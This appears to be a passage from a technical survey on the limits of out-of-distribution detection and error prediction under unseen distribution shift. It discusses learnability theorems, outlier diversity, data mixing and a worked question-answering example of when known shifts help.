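Suppose the passages in the encyclopaedia and news questions always spell out the month. After release, a company uses the system on its invoices, which carry dates such as 03/04/2026. When a user asks for the month of that invoice, the model answers "March". This is right if the company is American and wrong if it is British. Suppose also that both kinds of company issue invoices only in the first twelve days of the month, so that no date gives the convention away. American and British invoices can then contain the same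 text and lead to the same questions. (Dates such as 03/03 cause no trouble, so the example leaves them out.)

The argument against a guarantee has five steps.

1. A training method turns the developer's examples into a rule for when to answer.
2. The encyclopaedia and news examples are the same whether the system later receives American or British invoices.
3. The method therefore produces the same rule in both cases.
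4. The rule should accept every such answer on American invoices and none on British ones.
5. So it must do badly on at least one of them.

If the rule accepts a share s of these answers, it is wrong on 1 − s of the American invoices and on s of the British ones. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Neither more news questions nor a cleverer method would help, because the third step holds for any method.

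Restricting the problem to covariate shift doesn't help either. Covariate shift requires an input to have the same correct answer as it would in the source. The source contains no numerical dates, so both countries' invoices meet this requirement.

The fourth step of the argument assumes that both kinds of invoice might occur, so the argument does not show that known examples are useless. It does not apply to a developer who sells only to American companies. The positive results below all assume that some unseen shifts won't occur, so their practical value depends on whether that assumption is true.

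### A definition of learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked which exclusions make OOD detection possible. The article extends a 2022 paper, which covered risk, to AUROC. Their detector trains on source data alone, so the theorems are not directly about known shifts, but they show what information is missing when no shift is known.

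The detector must either assign an input to one of the source classes or call it an outlier. A domain is a source distribution paired with an outlier distribution, and π is the share of outliers at test time. OOD detection is learnable for a set of domains if some training method satisfies

E[R(trained detector) − min_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set, where ε(n) falls to zero as the number n of source examples grows. R is the risk on the mixture of source inputs and outliers, and h ranges over all the detectors that the method could choose. The trained detector doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to approach the best available one.

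For this to be possible when nobody knows π, the following condition must hold for every value of π:

min_h R(h) = (1−π)·min_h R_in(h) + π·min_h R_out(h).

R_in is the risk on source inputs, and R_out is the risk on outliers. The right-hand side allows one detector for source inputs and another for outliers, so the condition requires a single detector to perform as well on both as two detectors chosen separately.

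Overlap between source and outliers can break this condition. Suppose 20% of source images and 50% of outliers are too blurred to tell apart, while the rest are easy to distinguish. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on the source, and one that rejects everything makes none on outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector has to either accept or reject the blurred images, so it makes mistakes on the outliers or on the source.

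| Share of outliers at test time | Risk if it accepts blurred images | Risk if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

The risk is never zero, and the better choice depends on the share of outliers. A training set of source images doesn't reveal that share, so no method can approach the best risk in both rows. This is the idea behind Fang and colleagues' first impossibility theorem, which covers the set of all possible domains. They add that outliers resembling the source may overlap with it, and leave open whether detecting such outliers is feasible.

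Excluding overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable. Their second theorem concerns detectors with a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points they can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. Under mild further conditions, no method using such detectors can learn OOD detection for all domains without overlap.

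Fang and colleagues also found cases in which OOD detection is learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If source and outliers do not overlap, a large enough network can learn the task. For ordinary fully connected networks, this case is the only one in which they can learn it for all domains without overlap.
- **Finitely many source distributions.** The task is learnable exactly when, for each source, one detector is nearly the best available both on that source and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. They call this compatibility.
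- **A minimum distance.** If every outlier is more than a fixed distance from the source, the task is learnable with a suitable class of detectors.

Digital images meet the first condition, but this helps little in practice. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. We can infer little about a training set of 50,000 from a guarantee about ever larger samples.

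Compatibility is closer to what a developer needs to know. The equivalent condition for error prediction fails in the invoice example, because no single rule is good for both countries. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Letting the sample size depend on the source

Detectors often work reasonably well in practice, which seems at odds with these results. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that the results are pessimistic partly because they use uniform learnability, which requires one sample size to be enough for every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the method may keep drawing source examples until it has enough, provided that it eventually stops, so a complicated source can require more examples than a simple one.

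The table gives their main results, again for detectors trained without outliers. The first column lists what the developer may assume. "Bounded" means that no two source inputs are more than a known distance apart.

| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | possible | possible if the source is bounded |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for source or outliers | possible | possible if the source is bounded |
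| No overlap, and a convex source region | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a source that has a density | possible | impossible in two or more dimensions, even if the source is bounded |

When there is a gap, the method accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an outlier, because every outlier is more than τ from all training examples. It also rejects source inputs in regions that the sample missed, but these regions matter less as the sample grows.

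A smooth density has a similar effect. Garov and Chaudhuri assume Hölder continuity, which limits how much a density can change over a short distance. If the outlier density is zero wherever the source occurs, it must stay low nearby, so few outliers can lie very close to the source.

The uniform guarantee for a source with a gap can require enormous samples. The proof divides the space around the source into at most

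(2·√d·R/τ)^d

small cubes, where d is the number of dimensions and R the greatest distance between two source inputs. The sample has to reach every cube that contains a non-negligible share of the source. If R is ten times τ, there are 800 cubes in two dimensions, and about 155,000 examples guarantee a risk below 5% with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions there are about 10^18 cubes. Practical detectors may need far fewer examples than the proof does, but the theorem can't explain why they work on images with thousands of dimensions.

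Without a gap or smoothness, the absence of overlap is not enough even for non-uniform learning. The proof resembles the invoice example. In one case, the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outliers are elsewhere. In the other, the source has a tiny gap, and all the outliers lie at a single point y inside it. The detector should therefore accept y in the first case and reject it in the second. But if the gap is a millionth wide, a sample of 1,000 from the first source has a 99.9% chance of missing that interval, so the training data look the same in both cases. For any larger sample, the gap can be made narrower.

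Suppose the method accepts each point between 0 and 1 with probability p. Its risk is then about (1−π)(1−p) or more in the first case and π·p or more in the second. Raising p lowers one and raises the other. They are equal when p = 1−π, and both are then

π(1−π).

No method can guarantee a lower risk than this. When half the inputs are outliers, the limit is 25%, although a detector chosen for the actual case would make no mistakes. The result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that ordinary learnability is enough if some available detector does both jobs well.

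Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and perhaps because tests use typical cases while the theorems require success in the worst case. This is plausible, but if they are right, success on a benchmark is evidence only about shifts with the same favourable properties.

Known shifts cannot establish the missing distance τ. The developer can measure how far the news questions are from the source and set τ slightly lower, but trivia questions might be closer than that. Measuring more known shifts can rule out values of τ that are too large, but an unseen shift could still be closer to the source than whatever value the developer settles on.

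### An error bound for diverse outliers

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, analysed training with auxiliary outliers. They call one outlier set more diverse than another if it covers all the same semantic classes and at least one more. A set of buses, guitars and dogs is therefore more diverse than a set of buses and guitars. The definition can't be used to compare buses and guitars with chairs and apples, or even with a hundred classes that include neither buses nor guitars.

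They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a detector's error at test time is at most the sum of six terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Training error | the detector's mistakes on the source examples and auxiliary outliers |
| Reducible error | how far the detector differs from an ideal one for the training distribution, counted where training and test distributions differ |
| Distribution shift error | the most that any detector ideal for the training distribution can disagree, on test inputs, with one ideal for the test distribution |
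| Complexity | how easily this class of detectors can fit random labels |
| √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) | the uncertainty from having only M training examples |
| β | four times the lowest test error that any detector in the class can achieve |

Training can reduce the first two terms, and more examples reduce the fifth, which is only 0.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Neither training nor more examples changes the distribution shift error. If the auxiliary set contains only buses, the ideal detectors for training may include one that accepts every guitar. Adding guitars to the set rules that detector out. The remaining candidates are a subset of the earlier ones, so the worst of them cannot be worse than before. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that a more diverse set gives an equal or lower bound.

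The theorem assumes that the auxiliary outliers are among those that could occur at test time, and that one detector can be ideal for both distributions. It doesn't assume that the other outliers resemble the auxiliary ones. This makes it widely applicable, but it also means we can't use it to predict how much an added class will help. For example, training with guitars as auxiliary outliers may not rule out any of the detectors that accept trousers as in-distribution.

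The result applies to an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can rise while that bound falls. It also applies to all outliers together rather than to each kind separately. In Ye and colleagues' clothing experiment, replacing half of the labelled sneakers with shirts made the set more diverse in this sense but made trousers harder to detect.

The better evidence for diversity comes from an experiment by Yao and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as the source. They first reduced the size of the auxiliary set while keeping 1,000 classes, and detection hardly changed. They then kept the size at 10% of the full set and reduced the number of classes, and every method they tested became much worse. Because the size was fixed, this drop can't be due to having fewer images, whereas in earlier experiments extra classes may also have brought extra images.

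Since more classes are expensive to collect, they propose making new outliers by mixing pairs of old ones,

λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1 that tends to favour whichever image the model finds more like the source. On CIFAR-100, the share of accepted outliers was 16.3% without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary random mixing and 8.5% with their version. On ImageNet-200, their version raised the average AUROC from 88.2% to 89.4%, compared with the same loss on unmixed outliers.

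The theory behind the mixing assumes that blending two kinds of outlier produces a new kind of outlier. This can fail when the source lies between them. If the outliers lie at −3 and 3 and the source lies around 0, the midpoint of the outliers is a source input. This failure is less likely with photographs. If the source contains cats, for example, a blend of a bus and a guitar doesn't look like one of them.

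### Auxiliary data that resemble the test

Choi, Tajwar and Lee (2023) rely on a stronger assumption to get a stronger guarantee in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*. They propose training a model to be unconfident on an "uncertainty dataset", and prove that the model will detect unknown test examples if this dataset contains unknown examples similar to them. This holds even if the dataset also contains source examples, so the developer need not filter them out. They apply the method to both selective classification and OOD detection, gathering the uncertainty dataset differently for each.

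The loss from outlier exposure can illustrate why filtering is unnecessary. For one kind of input, let a be how common it is in the source data, and let b be λ times how common it is in the auxiliary data, where λ is now the weight of the outlier loss. If the classifier has k classes and can fit each kind of input separately, the loss is lowest when the probability of the correct class is

(a + b/k) / (a + b).

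Suppose there are three classes, λ is 0.5, and the auxiliary set is half source images and half buses. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Input | a | b | Best top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 1 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Bus | 0 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Guitar | 0 | 0 | none defined |

The source images in the auxiliary set lower the classifier's confidence on source images at test time, but this confidence remains far above its confidence on buses, so the detector can still separate the two. Guitars appear in neither set, so the loss gives them no target. Whether the classifier is unconfident about guitars depends on how its training on buses generalises.

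The guarantee therefore leaves little about the test shift unseen. The shift is known if the auxiliary set contains examples of it, but can still count as unseen if the set contains only similar examples. In that case, the guarantee depends on whether the examples are similar enough, which a developer can't determine before receiving test inputs. One practical option is to save users' unlabelled inputs and train on them, which is easier when nobody has to filter out the familiar ones. Like domain adaptation, this handles a shift that has already begun, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one.

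### Testing three conditions on one example

Apart from the theorems, the experiments suggest that a known shift might be useful if its inputs resemble those of the unseen shift, if the known data is diverse, or if the same confidence signal indicates errors in both shifts.

A question-answering model gives each answer either high or low confidence, and on every dataset half of its answers get high confidence. An error predictor uses this confidence level and whether the passage is short or long. The table gives the share of answers that are correct.

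| Dataset | Role | Passages | Sure answers right | Unsure answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | source | short | 95% | 60% |
| News | known shift | long | 70% | 30% |
| Forum posts | optional second known shift | short | 70% | 30% |
| Contracts | optional second known shift | long | 20% | 60% |
| Trivia | unseen shift | long | 70% | 30% |
| Insurance policies | unseen shift | long | 20% | 60% |
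| Recipes | unseen shift | short | 70% | 30% |

The system answers when the predictor estimates at least a 50% chance that the answer is right. It gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets zero for abstaining. Training uses the same number of questions from each dataset.

When the predictor is trained on source data alone, it has only short passages to learn from, and both of its estimates are above 50%, so the system answers every question. With news added, the predictor learns that unsure answers about long passages are right only 30% of the time, and the system stops giving them. On 100 trivia questions, it now gives 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a score of 20. The next table shows the score per 100 questions for each choice of training data.

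| Test dataset | Source only | Source and news | Source, news and forum posts | Source, news and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 55 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| Trivia | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Insurance policies | −20 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Similar inputs are not enough for a known shift to help with an unseen one. Trivia and insurance policies both have long passages, as news does, so to the predictor, both look equally similar to news. Labelled news examples help with trivia but worsen the score on insurance policies, because there the low-confidence answers are the better ones.

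A shared signal is not enough on its own, because the predictor must also recognise that it applies. Sure and unsure answers are right equally often on recipes and news, yet news examples don't help with recipes. Recipe passages are short, so the predictor treats them like the source. Trivia meets both conditions, and it is the only unseen shift that news examples alone help with. These conditions could also explain why some pairs of datasets helped each other more than others in Kamath and colleagues' experiments.

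Both optional datasets make the known data more diverse, but they have different effects. Forum posts extend the benefit to recipes but don't help with insurance policies. They also lower performance on the source by 10 points, because the predictor can't distinguish short forum posts from short encyclopaedia passages. Contracts prevent the loss on insurance policies but remove the gain on trivia. The predictor now estimates a 45% chance that each answer about a long passage is correct, so the system abstains on all of them. More detailed inputs might let the predictor tell contracts from news, but it would then have to classify trivia as closer to one or the other.

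Diversity seems to help here only by making it more likely that some known dataset resembles the unseen shift in both inputs and signal. We cannot tell from the number of datasets whether one does.

### What a developer can check and when

Before release, a developer can check how diverse the known data is by listing the datasets and what they cover, but can't tell from that list whether the data covers the shift that users' inputs will introduce.

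The developer can compare the inputs of the known shifts with one another beforehand, but can compare them with those of an unseen shift only once its inputs arrive. Comparing inputs doesn't require correct answers, so the developer can start with the first users. In the example, the comparison would show that recipes have short passages, unlike news, but would show no difference between trivia and insurance policies.

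Checking for a shared signal requires graded answers. With at least two known shifts, the developer can train on one and test on the other before release. Like measuring Lee and Kang's angle between outlier datasets, this cannot be done with news alone. News and contracts would fail the test, showing the developer that confidence does not mean the same thing on all long passages. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because news and forum posts would pass without revealing the problem with insurance policies.

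The developer can check the signal on the unseen shift only afterwards, by grading some of the system's answers. A sample of 20 sure answers can be enough, because about 14 would be right on trivia and about 4 on insurance policies. The developer should also grade some answers that the system withheld, because grading only the ones it gave can't reveal that the unsure answers about insurance policies were more often right.
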